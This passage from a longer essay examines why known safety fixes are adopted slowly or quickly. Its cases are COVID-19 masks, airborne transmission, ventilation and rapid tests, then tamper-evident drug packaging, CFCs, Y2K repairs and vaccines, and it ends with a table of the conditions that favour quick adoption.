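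The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that richer countries want researchers and companies to have anonymous access to pathogen sequences. Poorer countries fear that they would then hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines made from it. Both positions make sense, because delays in sharing a sequence could slow down work on a vaccine, and it is hard to hold a company to a promise if nobody can identify it.

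Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. After another round in November, the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

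## Masks, ventilation and rapid tests from 2020

Before vaccines arrived, people could slow the spread of COVID-19 by wearing masks, bringing clean air into shared rooms and, from the second half of 2020, using cheap rapid tests. The warning date for all three is January 2020, when Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was passing from person to person. Most governments had adopted masks by that summer. Rapid home tests took longer, and most existing buildings still have no better ventilation than before. The delays for masks and tests were much shorter than those for lead and asbestos, but even a month's delay mattered because infections were doubling every few days in March 2020.

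### Official advice on masks

In late February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public from the virus and that health workers needed them. The WHO advised healthy people not to wear masks, and in early April it still said there was no evidence that wearing them helped in the community.

Officials gave two main reasons for not recommending masks to the public. Hospitals were running out of them, and trials of masks against influenza had mostly found no clear benefit to the public. Some officials also worried that people would touch their faces more often or stop keeping their distance. Many people saw a conflict between the two main reasons, since masks that did nothing for the public would presumably do nothing for nurses. Few officials explained that nurses' situation is different because they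 spend all day near sick people, have training and often wear respirators instead of ordinary masks.

Researchers found that many people spread the virus before they had symptoms, so giving masks only to the sick was no longer enough. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April, and the WHO changed its advice on 5 June. England required masks on public transport from 15 June and in shops from 24 July. The Czech government had required masks in mid-March, and people there sewed their own, which left hospital supplies untouched. If the fix dates from the Czech rule, American advice came about two weeks late and the rule for English shops four months late.

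In February 2020 it was reasonable to doubt whether masks helped, but it was an error to tell people that masks did not work, because nobody had shown that. Officials could have admitted that they were unsure and asked people to leave medical masks for hospitals. Cloth masks cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit could have justified trying them.

### The Bangladesh trial

The largest trial of masks during the pandemic covered about 342,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages from November 2020 to April 2021. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues randomly chose half the villages for a campaign to increase mask wearing (*Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, 2022). Households in those villages received free masks, surgical in about two-thirds of the villages and cloth in the rest. Local leaders wore masks in public, and promoters asked people without a mask to put one on. *Instrumental variables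 for implementation science* reports that mask wearing was 13.3% in the control villages and 42.3% in the campaign villages.

The researchers asked people about symptoms and took blood samples from those who had symptoms and consented. The main outcome, the share of people with both symptoms and antibodies to the virus, was about 9% lower in the mask villages (prevalence ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.00). Where people received surgical masks, it was 35% lower among those over 60. Cloth masks alone had no clear effect.

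Abaluck points out in *A conversation with Jason Abaluck, Professor, Economics, Yale University School of Management* that these figures show the effect of raising mask wearing by about 30 percentage points, not the effect of everyone wearing a mask. If the benefit grew in proportion, which nobody has tested, going from no masks to universal masking would cut infections by about a third.

*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* raises the serious objection that the staff who enrolled households knew which villages were getting masks, and recorded 178,322 people in those villages but only 163,861 in the control villages. The number of confirmed cases was almost the same, with 1,086 in the mask villages and 1,106 in the control villages, so the lower rate in the mask villages comes mostly from dividing by a larger population. If staff tried harder to enrol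 people there, and the extra people were healthier than average, masks might have had no effect. The result for older people is harder to explain this way, but it comes from one of several subgroups. Surgical masks most likely still had a small benefit, though the trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, updated *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* in January 2023. The review pooled trials of medical masks, mostly in the community. Compared with no masks, the relative risk was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09) for illness resembling influenza or COVID-19 and 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) for laboratory-confirmed infections.

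Tom Jefferson, the lead author, told an interviewer there was no evidence that masks made any difference. Newspaper columnists took this as proof that masks don't work. Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called this interpretation inaccurate and misleading. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slowed the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive.

The distinction matters because many people in these trials did not wear the masks. In a Danish trial in spring 2020, only 46% of those assigned to masks said they had worn them as instructed. If a mask reduces the wearer's risk by 20% and a campaign persuades an extra 40% of people to wear one, the average risk falls by only 8%, well within the range that the review could not rule out. The Danish trial also measured only protection for the wearer, so it could not detect benefits to other people. Most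 of the other trials were about influenza.

Jefferson was right that the trials had not demonstrated a benefit, but they were too imprecise to rule one out. They also provide little evidence about the effect of a well-fitting respirator. The cloth masks in Bangladesh filtered out 37% of test particles, while an N95 respirator must filter out at least 95%.

### Droplets, aerosols and the five-micron rule

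When people breathe, talk or cough, they release wet particles of many sizes. Doctors traditionally called the large ones droplets and thought they fell to the ground within a metre or two. The small ones, called aerosols, can float and build up in a room like smoke. Keeping a distance and washing hands should work well against a virus that spreads mainly in droplets, but if it spreads in aerosols, people also need ventilation and tightly fitting masks.

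For decades, medical guidance put the dividing line at 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Physics does not support that line. In still air, a small sphere falls at a speed given by Stokes's law:

v = ρgd² / 18μ

Here ρ is the density of the particle, g is the acceleration of gravity, d is the particle's diameter and μ is the viscosity of air. A 5-micron water droplet falls at about 0.76 millimetres a second, so it takes more than half an hour to reach the floor from a height of 1.5 metres. Because the diameter is squared, a 100-micron droplet falls roughly 400 times as fast and lands in about five seconds. Droplets also shrink as they dry, which keeps them in the air longer.

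William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, had worked out most of this in 1934 and put the dividing line near 100 microns. In 2021 Katherine Randall and colleagues traced how 5 microns seems to have replaced it. Tuberculosis bacteria have to reach the deepest parts of the lungs to cause infection, and only particles smaller than about 5 microns get there easily. Health officials apparently confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air, and later writers copied the number from one another.

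Doctors also had an older reason to doubt that infections spread through the air. In the 19th century many doctors blamed disease on bad air, and public health officials had worked to shift attention to germs, hands and water. Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued in 1910 that close contact explained most infections and that fear of the air distracted people from cleanliness. This is another theory conflict, though Chapin's theory was a great improvement on the one it replaced.

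The guidance sometimes contradicted itself. A paper in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence gives the WHO's definition of droplets as particles larger than 5 microns, then states that particles of 5 to 10 microns can stay in the air beyond 2 metres.

### The dispute over airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It had some grounds for thinking that droplets mattered most. According to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the related viruses behind SARS and MERS spread by direct contact, indirect contact and respiratory routes, and knowledge of how a virus spreads builds up over a long time. People also caught COVID-19 mostly from those near them, and each case infected far fewer others than a case of measles, the classic airborne disease. But aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so infection at close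 range was consistent with either route.

More direct evidence of airborne spread came from a choir in Washington state. On 10 March 2020, 61 people, one of whom had symptoms, attended a rehearsal that lasted two and a half hours. Fifty-two of the other 60 probably or certainly caught the virus. This did not prove airborne spread, because the singers had sat close together and shared snacks, but droplets and dirty hands could hardly explain so many infections in one evening.

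Barry Jones, of an alliance of health workers' groups that campaigned on airborne spread, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a government advisory group had reported on 14 April 2020 that aerosol transmission was likely. He said the group had also put the dividing line between aerosols and droplets at 100 microns, and that the officials who wrote infection guidance ignored it.

In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, supported by 239 scientists, publicly appealed to health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Within days, the WHO accepted that it could not rule out aerosol transmission in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It revised its public advice more fully in 2021. In April 2024 it published new terminology, agreed with several national health agencies and outside experts, which dropped the division at 5 microns. The new terms are "infectious respiratory particles", for particles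 of every size, and "through the air", for both inhaling them and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth.

In March 2020, the WHO could reasonably think that most infections came from droplets, but not announce that the virus was not airborne. It had little evidence against aerosol transmission and treated the lack of proof that this occurred as proof that it did not. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, on healthcare, similarly calls the early British guidance flawed. It recommends that future guidance treat every plausible route of transmission as possible until there is enough evidence to exclude it.

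### Respirators in British hospitals

Britain chose masks for its health workers based on the droplet theory. National guidance generally reserved FFP3 respirators, the most protective disposable type in Europe, for procedures that doctors thought produced aerosols, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. Staff who cared for coughing COVID-19 patients on ordinary wards usually had surgical masks, which leak around the edges.

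Respirators were scarce in early 2020, so some rationing was unavoidable. By the end of the year, the official group that wrote the guidance was divided. The BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* describes minutes from 22 December 2020 in which Colin Brown, of Public Health England, said that the understanding of aerosol transmission had changed and raised the idea of moving to FFP3 respirators as a precaution. Greater Manchester Hazards Centre (2026), a workplace safety campaign group, complains that the guidance kept its assumption of droplet transmission for more than fifteen months. Officials changed the guidance on 17 January 2022, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, to say that respirators should be available to all relevant staff where a risk assessment called for them.

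Susan Hopkins, a senior official at the UK Health Security Agency, told the inquiry that the evidence for FFP3 masks over surgical ones was weak. The evidence from trials gives her claim some support. A trial published in 2022 randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers, mainly in Canada, Pakistan and Egypt, to wear surgical masks or N95 respirators when caring for COVID-19 patients. About 10.5% of the surgical mask group and 9.3% of the respirator group caught the disease. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the results were consistent with anything from a substantial benefit to a modest disadvantage from respirators. Some participants probably caught the virus away from work, where neither device protected them.

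The inquiry left open whether staff should be given FFP3 respirators. It found no conclusive evidence to support doing so, which disappointed the doctors' union, according to the BMA's *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*. Occupational hygienists, who protect workers from hazards such as dust, were more scathing. BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn* calls the request for more research indefensible, because hospitals already use FFP3 masks against other airborne infections.

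The hygienists have the better argument about what to do by default. Laboratory tests show that respirators filter and fit better than surgical masks, and builders don't have to wait for a randomised trial before wearing one against asbestos. British guidance put the burden of proof on the people asking for protection, which was hard to defend by late 2020, even though the size of the benefit remained uncertain.

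### Clean air in buildings

Ventilation replaces air that people have breathed out with air from outside, and filters can remove particles from air that stays in the room. A standard way to estimate the benefit is the Wells-Riley equation, which gives the chance that a person in a well-mixed room becomes infected:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

I is the number of infectious people, q is how many infectious doses each releases per hour, p is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours and Q is the flow of clean air. At low risks, doubling Q roughly halves the chance of infection. At high risks, the reduction is smaller. In the choir, 52 of 60 people fell ill. The equation predicts that about 38 would still have fallen ill with twice as much clean air, and about 24 with four times as much. The equation leaves out the denser cloud of particles near an infected person, which better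 room ventilation does less to remove.

The evidence from real buildings is encouraging but not strong. A CDC study of 169 elementary schools in Georgia in late 2020 found 39% fewer cases in schools that had improved ventilation. Adding filters was associated with a larger reduction than opening windows and using fans alone. Schools that improved ventilation may also have been more careful in other ways, so ventilation may not account for the whole difference.

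Opening a window is free apart from the lost heat, and a portable filter may cost a few hundred dollars. People also built effective ones from a household fan and furnace filters for about $100. Rebuilding an old school's ventilation is much more expensive, so only the simple measures clearly meet the cost test for a tractable problem. The fix date for these measures is about mid-2020, when there was good evidence of airborne spread.

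English care homes could not spend money from the government's Infection Control Fund on air filters until the end of 2021, according to Lara Wong's *Covid Inquiry Modules 6 and 7*, written for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group representing people at high risk from COVID-19. The inquiry's healthcare report found that hospital guidance should have stressed ventilation much earlier, and that the delay probably came from the belief that the virus did not ordinarily spread in aerosols. Wong notes that the word "airborne" appears 38 times in that report but never in the inquiry's report on care homes, published seven months later in October 2026.

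In 2023 ASHRAE, the American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published Standard 241 specifically for infectious aerosols. It sets clean air targets for periods of high infection risk, including 15 litres a second per person in offices and 20 in classrooms. The office figure is nearly double the usual American minimum. Outside air and filtered air both count towards the targets. The standard is voluntary unless a government writes it into law. England's building rules, revised in 2022, specify a minimum of 10 litres a second per person for new offices and air quality monitors in some rooms. They do little for existing buildings, so for most people the fix has not yet been adopted.

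Clean air is another invisible benefit, and landlords who pay for better ventilation don't get most of it.

### Why a less sensitive test can prevent more infections

The standard COVID-19 test, PCR, copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. It is very sensitive, but samples normally go to a laboratory, and in 2020 results often took days. A rapid antigen test, also called a lateral flow test, detects the virus's proteins on a paper strip in 15 to 30 minutes, but it needs much more virus than PCR to turn positive.

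In a paper published in November 2020, Daniel Larremore and colleagues argued that the speed and frequency of testing mattered more than test sensitivity for stopping the spread. Their model assumed that PCR detects the virus at 1,000 copies per millilitre and an antigen test at 100,000, and that people become infectious at about a million. If the viral load grows from 1,000 copies to a billion in two days, which is within the range they considered, it increases tenfold every eight hours. The antigen test could then detect the infection 16 hours after PCR could, and about eight hours before the person becomes infectious.

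If a PCR result takes two days, the person will have been infectious for 24 hours when it arrives. A person who takes the less sensitive rapid test at hour 16 can isolate before infecting anyone. Few people will test at the right hour, so frequent testing matters. In the researchers' simulations, testing everyone twice a week with a rapid test reduced transmission by about 80%, compared with 58% for PCR tests whose results took two days.

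*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* had modelled a similar trade-off for a college with 5,000 students in July 2020. With a test that detected 70% of infections, the model projected 162 cases over an 80-day term if every student was tested daily and 1,840 if they were tested weekly. Raising the detection rate to 90% reduced the weekly-testing figure only to 1,118. With symptom screening alone, the model projected that nearly every student would catch the virus.

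Cheaper tests allow more frequent testing. *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* assumed $50 for a PCR test and $5 for an antigen test, so the budget for testing a tenth of the population each day by PCR could test everyone with antigen tests. Too many laboratory tests can be counterproductive. According to *SARS-CoV-2 screening*, a policy of testing people without symptoms in residential facilities overwhelmed English laboratories in late April 2020 and delayed results. In the paper's model, keeping demand slightly below capacity prevented more infections.

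These are all models, and they assume that people take the tests and isolate if positive.

### How American regulators judged home tests

In August 2020 the FDA authorised BinaxNOW, a $5 antigen test the size of a credit card that needed no laboratory equipment. That month is a reasonable fix date for the United States. But the authorisation covered only people whom a health professional suspected of having COVID-19 and who were within seven days of their first symptoms, and a professional had to perform the test. Those limits excluded the main use that Larremore and colleagues had in mind.

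The FDA judged rapid antigen tests as diagnostic devices, by how often they agreed with PCR. Its July 2020 guidance for developers of non-prescription home tests recommended a sensitivity of about 90%. That standard makes sense when a doctor is deciding how to treat one patient. In screening, though, the alternative to a rapid test is usually no test, and repeating the test every few days gives it more chances to catch an infection. PCR can also stay positive for weeks after people stop being infectious, so some of the infections that antigen tests miss no longer matter for transmission.

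The agency authorised its first home test for sale without a prescription in December 2020, at about $30, but few were available. In March 2021 it made approval easier for tests meant for repeated use, and at the end of the month it authorised BinaxNOW for people without symptoms to buy and use at home. The lag was about seven months. Shops charged around $24 for two tests, which was too much for most families to use them twice a week. Supplies ran short again that winter, and the government began posting free tests to households in January 2022.

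The FDA had reasons for caution. It had let antibody tests onto the market with little checking in spring 2020, and many were bad. In June 2021 it told Americans to stop using the Innova rapid test, which Britain was using in huge numbers, partly because it doubted the maker's performance claims. But the FDA could have demanded honest evidence without holding a screening tool to a diagnostic standard. The argument for a separate standard was public and well developed by autumn 2020, so the delay was an error given the evidence at the time, though it was shorter than critics often suggest. German supermarkets started selling home tests only in March 2021, and England offered free tests to everyone that April. Europe did better mainly on price and supply.

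### The case against mass testing

Some doctors and statisticians opposed government testing of millions of healthy people with rapid tests, objecting first that the tests missed too many infections. *An optimized stepwise algorithm combining rapid antigen and RT-qPCR* estimated that relying on antigen tests alone would have risked missing COVID-19 in 1,314 of 4,691 patients (28%). It also cites an early Cochrane review, which estimated that the tests detected 56.2% of infections on average and correctly gave negative results for 99.5% of uninfected people. When Liverpool offered tests to everyone in November 2020, the rapid test caught only 40% of the infections that PCR found in people without symptoms, but it caught 10 of the 11 infections with the most virus.

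A negative result also goes out of date quickly. According to calculations in *Viral dynamics of acute SARS-CoV-2 infection*, even a very sensitive test becomes less useful the earlier a person takes it before an event. Someone who relies on yesterday's negative result to visit a grandparent could do more harm than someone who never tested.

False positives are a problem when few people are infected, so mass testing makes more sense when infections are common. Suppose 100 people in a town of 100,000 have the virus. If everyone were tested, at the Cochrane averages the test would find 56 of them and wrongly flag about 500 others, who might lose several days' pay. A second test can correct most of these mistakes, and specificity in Liverpool was higher, at 99.9%.

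Slovakia tried mass rapid testing on the largest scale. On the weekend of 31 October 2020 it tested about 3.6 million people, roughly two-thirds of the population, and 38,359 tested positive. A week later it tested again in the 45 worst-affected counties. People who tested positive had to isolate with their households, and those who refused the test had to stay at home. Pavelka and colleagues reported in *Science* that the share of positive tests in those counties fell by 58% in a week. Slovakia had also closed restaurants and schools, but the researchers' modelling suggested that these restrictions could not explain the whole drop.

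Infections rose again within weeks, and Slovakia had one of the world's highest COVID-19 death rates that winter. Mass testing can isolate many infectious people at once, but a government has to repeat it or use the time gained to introduce other measures. *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19* cautions that many countries could not sustain the expense.

Britain tested more persistently. An adviser told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Scottish government scientists were discussing millions of tests a day around May 2020 and considered speed as important as scale. In its evidence to the inquiry, the health department said that lateral flow tests later made a major expansion of testing possible. The whole test, trace and isolate programme had a budget of £37 billion, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Most of what the programme paid for was something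 other than rapid home testing, so the total is of little use in judging whether the home tests were worth the money.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published in November 2026, found that British scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020 but the country had no widespread testing for months, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. When the government stopped testing and tracing in the community in March 2020, it had too few tests and too little laboratory capacity to continue. The inquiry called the system "extremely effective" once established. In March 2021, however, a parliamentary committee had found no clear evidence of how much difference the programme had made. England had three national lockdowns in the first year of the pandemic.

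The inquiry also found that people told to isolate received too little money and practical help, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. From September 2020, some low-paid workers in England could claim £500 for isolating, but many others could not, and they could lose more than a week's wages if a free test came back positive.

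## Safety fixes that were adopted quickly

A list of famous delays cannot show how often societies neglect a cheap fix, because it includes only delayed cases. Suppose a country had 1,000 solvable safety problems and fixed 900 of them within two years. If historians later wrote about half of the 100 slow cases and 2% of the fast ones, readers would find 50 slow cases and 18 fast ones, and might conclude that nearly three-quarters of fixes come late, when the true share is a tenth. A few quick fixes, such as ether anaesthesia, are still famous, but hardly anyone thinks of the foil seal on a painkiller bottle as a safety reform.

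This kind of selection can change what researchers conclude about causes as well as rates. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known political science studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time.

A fair sample would start from a list of hazards that somebody compiled before knowing how people would respond, such as every recommendation that an accident investigation board made in a given decade. Researchers would date each warning, fix and adoption. They would also keep the fixes that nobody has adopted yet, since dropping those would make the average lag look too short. The sample would have to be fairly large. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) warns that very small random samples can mislead too. If exactly half of all fixes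 were slow, a random set of seven would split five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time.

It is unclear whether anyone has assembled a sample of safety fixes that were adopted quickly. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers some 20 possible examples of people acting a decade or more before a threat arrived, each researched for about half an hour. The group found its cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. But it was looking for foresight rather than speed, and it gave Clair Patterson's work on lead a low score because he was responding to harm that had already begun.

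Choosing cases by outcome has one legitimate use, which *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* describes as testing for necessary conditions. For example, a single case of quick adoption without a visible harm would refute the claim that quick adoption requires one. The four cases below can therefore rule out some explanations, but they can't provide a success rate.

### Tamper-evident packaging

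At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller. Somebody had put cyanide in the capsules and returned the bottles to shop shelves. By 5 October, the maker, Johnson & Johnson, had recalled Tylenol nationwide at a cost of about $100 million, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020).

On 5 November, about five weeks after the first deaths, the FDA published a national rule requiring makers of most non-prescription drugs to use packages that would visibly show if anyone had opened them. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, gives the deadlines as February 1983 for capsules and liquids, May 1983 for tablets, and February 1984 for everything still on the shelves. The FDA staggered the dates so that companies would not compete for the same packaging machines at once.

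Tamper-resistant packaging had existed since the early 1900s, mostly to stop pilfering, and the law already required it for products such as milk and liquor. Because it was available before the poisonings showed that drugs needed it, it makes sense to count the delay from the poisonings. The FDA expected the packaging to cost 1 to 2 cents a unit, or $20 million to $40 million a year, while the industry's trade association predicted 2 to 10 cents. Hamm surveyed the drug makers and found that their prices had risen by more than their costs.

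The industry supported the rule. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had already passed its own, so companies could have faced different requirements in different places. In its *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker*, Johnson & Johnson told the health secretary that it wanted a uniform federal regulation. The poisoning happened after the bottles had reached the shops, so the company could have argued that it was not at fault. But an adviser recalled that it expected people to judge its response, not the cause, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). On 11 November the company unveiled new Tylenol packaging, a glued box containing a bottle with a plastic neck band and a foil seal.

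Even after the rule, contaminated capsules killed three people in 1986 and two more in 1991. The 1991 package met the federal standard and showed obvious damage, according to FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994). The foil had been cut, and the poisoned capsules were larger than the real ones, but the victims still took them. The FDA considered banning two-piece capsules but did not, partly because some drugs work only in that form. It did not require makers to seal the capsules as well as the packaging until 1998 (FDA 1998), 16 years after the first rule.

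### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came out of General Motors' laboratories in the 1920s, as leaded gasoline had. They were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The main reactions are:

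Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

American companies soon removed CFCs from spray cans because other propellants were available. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and other large brands followed before the federal ban. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the change put at risk up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. European governments rejected the American approach, and some manufacturers abroad were still using CFCs in spray cans when the treaty limiting CFCs was agreed more than a decade later.

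Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained on sale. In the early 1980s scientists cut their predictions of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. It also led the industry's opposition to further controls, according to Smith (1998). DuPont later explained that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual and so thought there was time to wait for better science.

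In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Its cause was still disputed in June 1986, when two DuPont scientists began a new analysis. They concluded that the expected growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September DuPont endorsed international limits.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later and agreed to halve production by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica then found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. An environmental lawyer called the decision "a late conversion", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will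 Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phaseout by 2000 and a fund to help poorer countries pay for it.

DuPont said it had followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered too. CFCs had earned little since the American spray-can market collapsed. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price unless governments restricted the cheaper product. Once governments did, buyers had little reason to resist, because the refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's price.

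Profit can't be the whole explanation, because DuPont was fighting regulation in 1980, when CFCs were already a poor business. By 1986 the company also had to consider the ozone hole, its own scientists' forecast and the threat of stricter American rules.

Whether CFCs were regulated quickly depends on when a fix is considered to have become available. The industry conceded in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within five years, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. But the substitutes might have been ready sooner if DuPont had kept working on them.

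### Year 2000 computer repairs

In the 1950s and 1960s, programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. They expected somebody to replace their software before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Much of that software was still running in the 1990s, and a program that read 00 as 1900 could miscalculate an age or a debt. People called this the Y2K bug.

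Computer specialists had talked about the Year 2000 bug since the 1980s, and programmers already knew how to rewrite the dates. But Congress didn't hold its first hearing until April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*, and President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs in February 1998. The response was quick after this late start. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $9 billion by the federal government, and world spending at $300 billion to $500 billion.

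Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs were the reason. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on them was wasted. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries did very little to prepare, yet none of these countries had serious trouble. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, but no failures of critical systems were reported that year. Quiggin thinks organisations should then have stopped looking for faults and fixed only those that appeared.

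Defenders of the spending reply that software companies distributed their patches worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*). The chairman of the Senate's Y2K committee said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Stephen Horn, who led a House inquiry, argued that company boards would never have let their firms waste so much of their own money (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000).

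Horn's argument is weak because a manager could reasonably fear a lawsuit if a computer failed but had little to fear from overspending. Quiggin also points out that patches could not have protected Italy if the official warnings were correct that somebody had to check huge numbers of devices one by one.

Quiggin had written sceptical newspaper columns before 2000, so he had a stake in the answer. He is more convincing about total spending than about the most important systems. Companies had presumably repaired those first, so the lack of visible trouble in 1999 is weak evidence of what would have happened without repairs. The bug was real, since over 70% of companies surveyed before the deadline said they had already had Y2K faults. But outsiders had noticed almost none of these faults, which suggests that fixing ordinary systems only after they failed would have been good enough, though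 Quiggin himself makes an exception for a few critical ones. Replacing every suspect device probably wasn't worth the money, though repairing a bank's main programs probably was well worth it.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Developing a vaccine can take 10 years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). The German company BioNTech began work on its COVID-19 vaccine in mid-January 2020, days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. BioNTech and its American partner, Pfizer, announced positive trial results on 9 November. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December and the FDA did so on 11 December.

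The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, began with almost $10 billion and supported six vaccines. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), their developers mostly followed the usual steps but overlapped some trial phases with each other and with animal studies. Governments also paid for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so taxpayers took on much of the financial risk. Germany gave BioNTech €375 million, and the United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer in advance for $1.95 billion.

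Most of those eleven months were spent developing and testing the fix, so that time doesn't count as adoption lag. After the trial results, British regulators took about three weeks to authorize it, and American regulators took about a month.

The governments that adopted COVID-19 vaccines quickly were much slower with cheaper measures such as home tests and cleaner indoor air. Vaccines suited the way governments already worked. A handful of companies could make them, one regulator in each country could approve them, and health services knew how to give injections. Regulators could also rely on the kind of trial they normally required, and the result was unusually clear. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received a placebo caught COVID-19, compared with 8 in a vaccine group of similar size. Better ventilation required separate decisions by millions of building owners, and no trial had shown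 nearly as clear a benefit.

### Conditions for quick adoption

| Condition | Drug packaging | CFCs | Y2K repairs | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, seven deaths | Partly: an ozone hole, but no identifiable victims | No, only minor faults | Yes |
| Named culprit | The capsules, though police never identified the poisoner | One family of chemicals | Two-digit dates | One virus |
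| Few actors | One regulator and about 80 drug makers | A few large producers | No, millions of organisations | A few companies and regulators |
| Available substitute | Yes, for decades | Yes for spray cans; still in development for refrigerators | Yes, but slow to install | No |
| Liability | A worry for drug makers | Not a major factor | Yes, fear of lawsuits | Reduced: US law shielded vaccine makers |
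| Deadline | Set by the FDA | Set by treaty | Set by the calendar | None |
| Profit from the fix | Yes, for packaging suppliers and Johnson & Johnson | Yes, for DuPont | Yes, for consultants | Yes, for vaccine makers |

Five of the seven conditions were each missing from at least one case, so quick adoption does not strictly require any of those five. The other two, a named culprit and a company that stood to profit from the fix, were present in every case. The first is almost part of the definition of a tractable problem, since people can rarely fix a harm whose cause they haven't identified. Profit looks more important, but it isn't always necessary. The Czech government required masks within weeks of the country's first COVID-19 cases, and people sewed their own.

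## The mechanisms that keep known fixes from being adopted

Eight mechanisms recur in the slow cases. Any of them could be wrong as an explanation, because a mechanism that was just as common where people acted quickly can't explain the delay.

Fixes are delayed when the people who would have to pay for them are not the people they protect. Asbestos is the clearest example. A firm can also lose out by adopting a fix before its competitors do, if the fix raises its costs without attracting customers. British millers mostly left folic acid out of their flour for this reason.

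Putting the burden of proof on people who warn of harm matters when a dangerous practice is already under way and nobody independent is investigating it. Leaded gasoline met both conditions for about four decades. Theory conflict requires an accepted explanation that gives no reason to adopt the fix, as the droplet theory of COVID-19 gave little reason to improve ventilation. Normalization of deviance requires an anomaly that keeps recurring without a disaster, like the eroded O-rings on the space shuttle.

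Fixes are harder to get adopted when nobody can point to a person they saved, as Lister found with antisepsis. Gawande describes a modern example from a hospital in northern India, where he saw a newborn boy swaddled apart from his mother in a freezing room. Holding a small baby against the mother's skin costs nothing and cuts deaths by a third. The nurse had learned this in a class and had offered it, but the mother said she was too cold, and the nurse saw no reason to insist. A baby who is a few degrees too cold looks healthy, and he has usually gone home by the time he falls ill.

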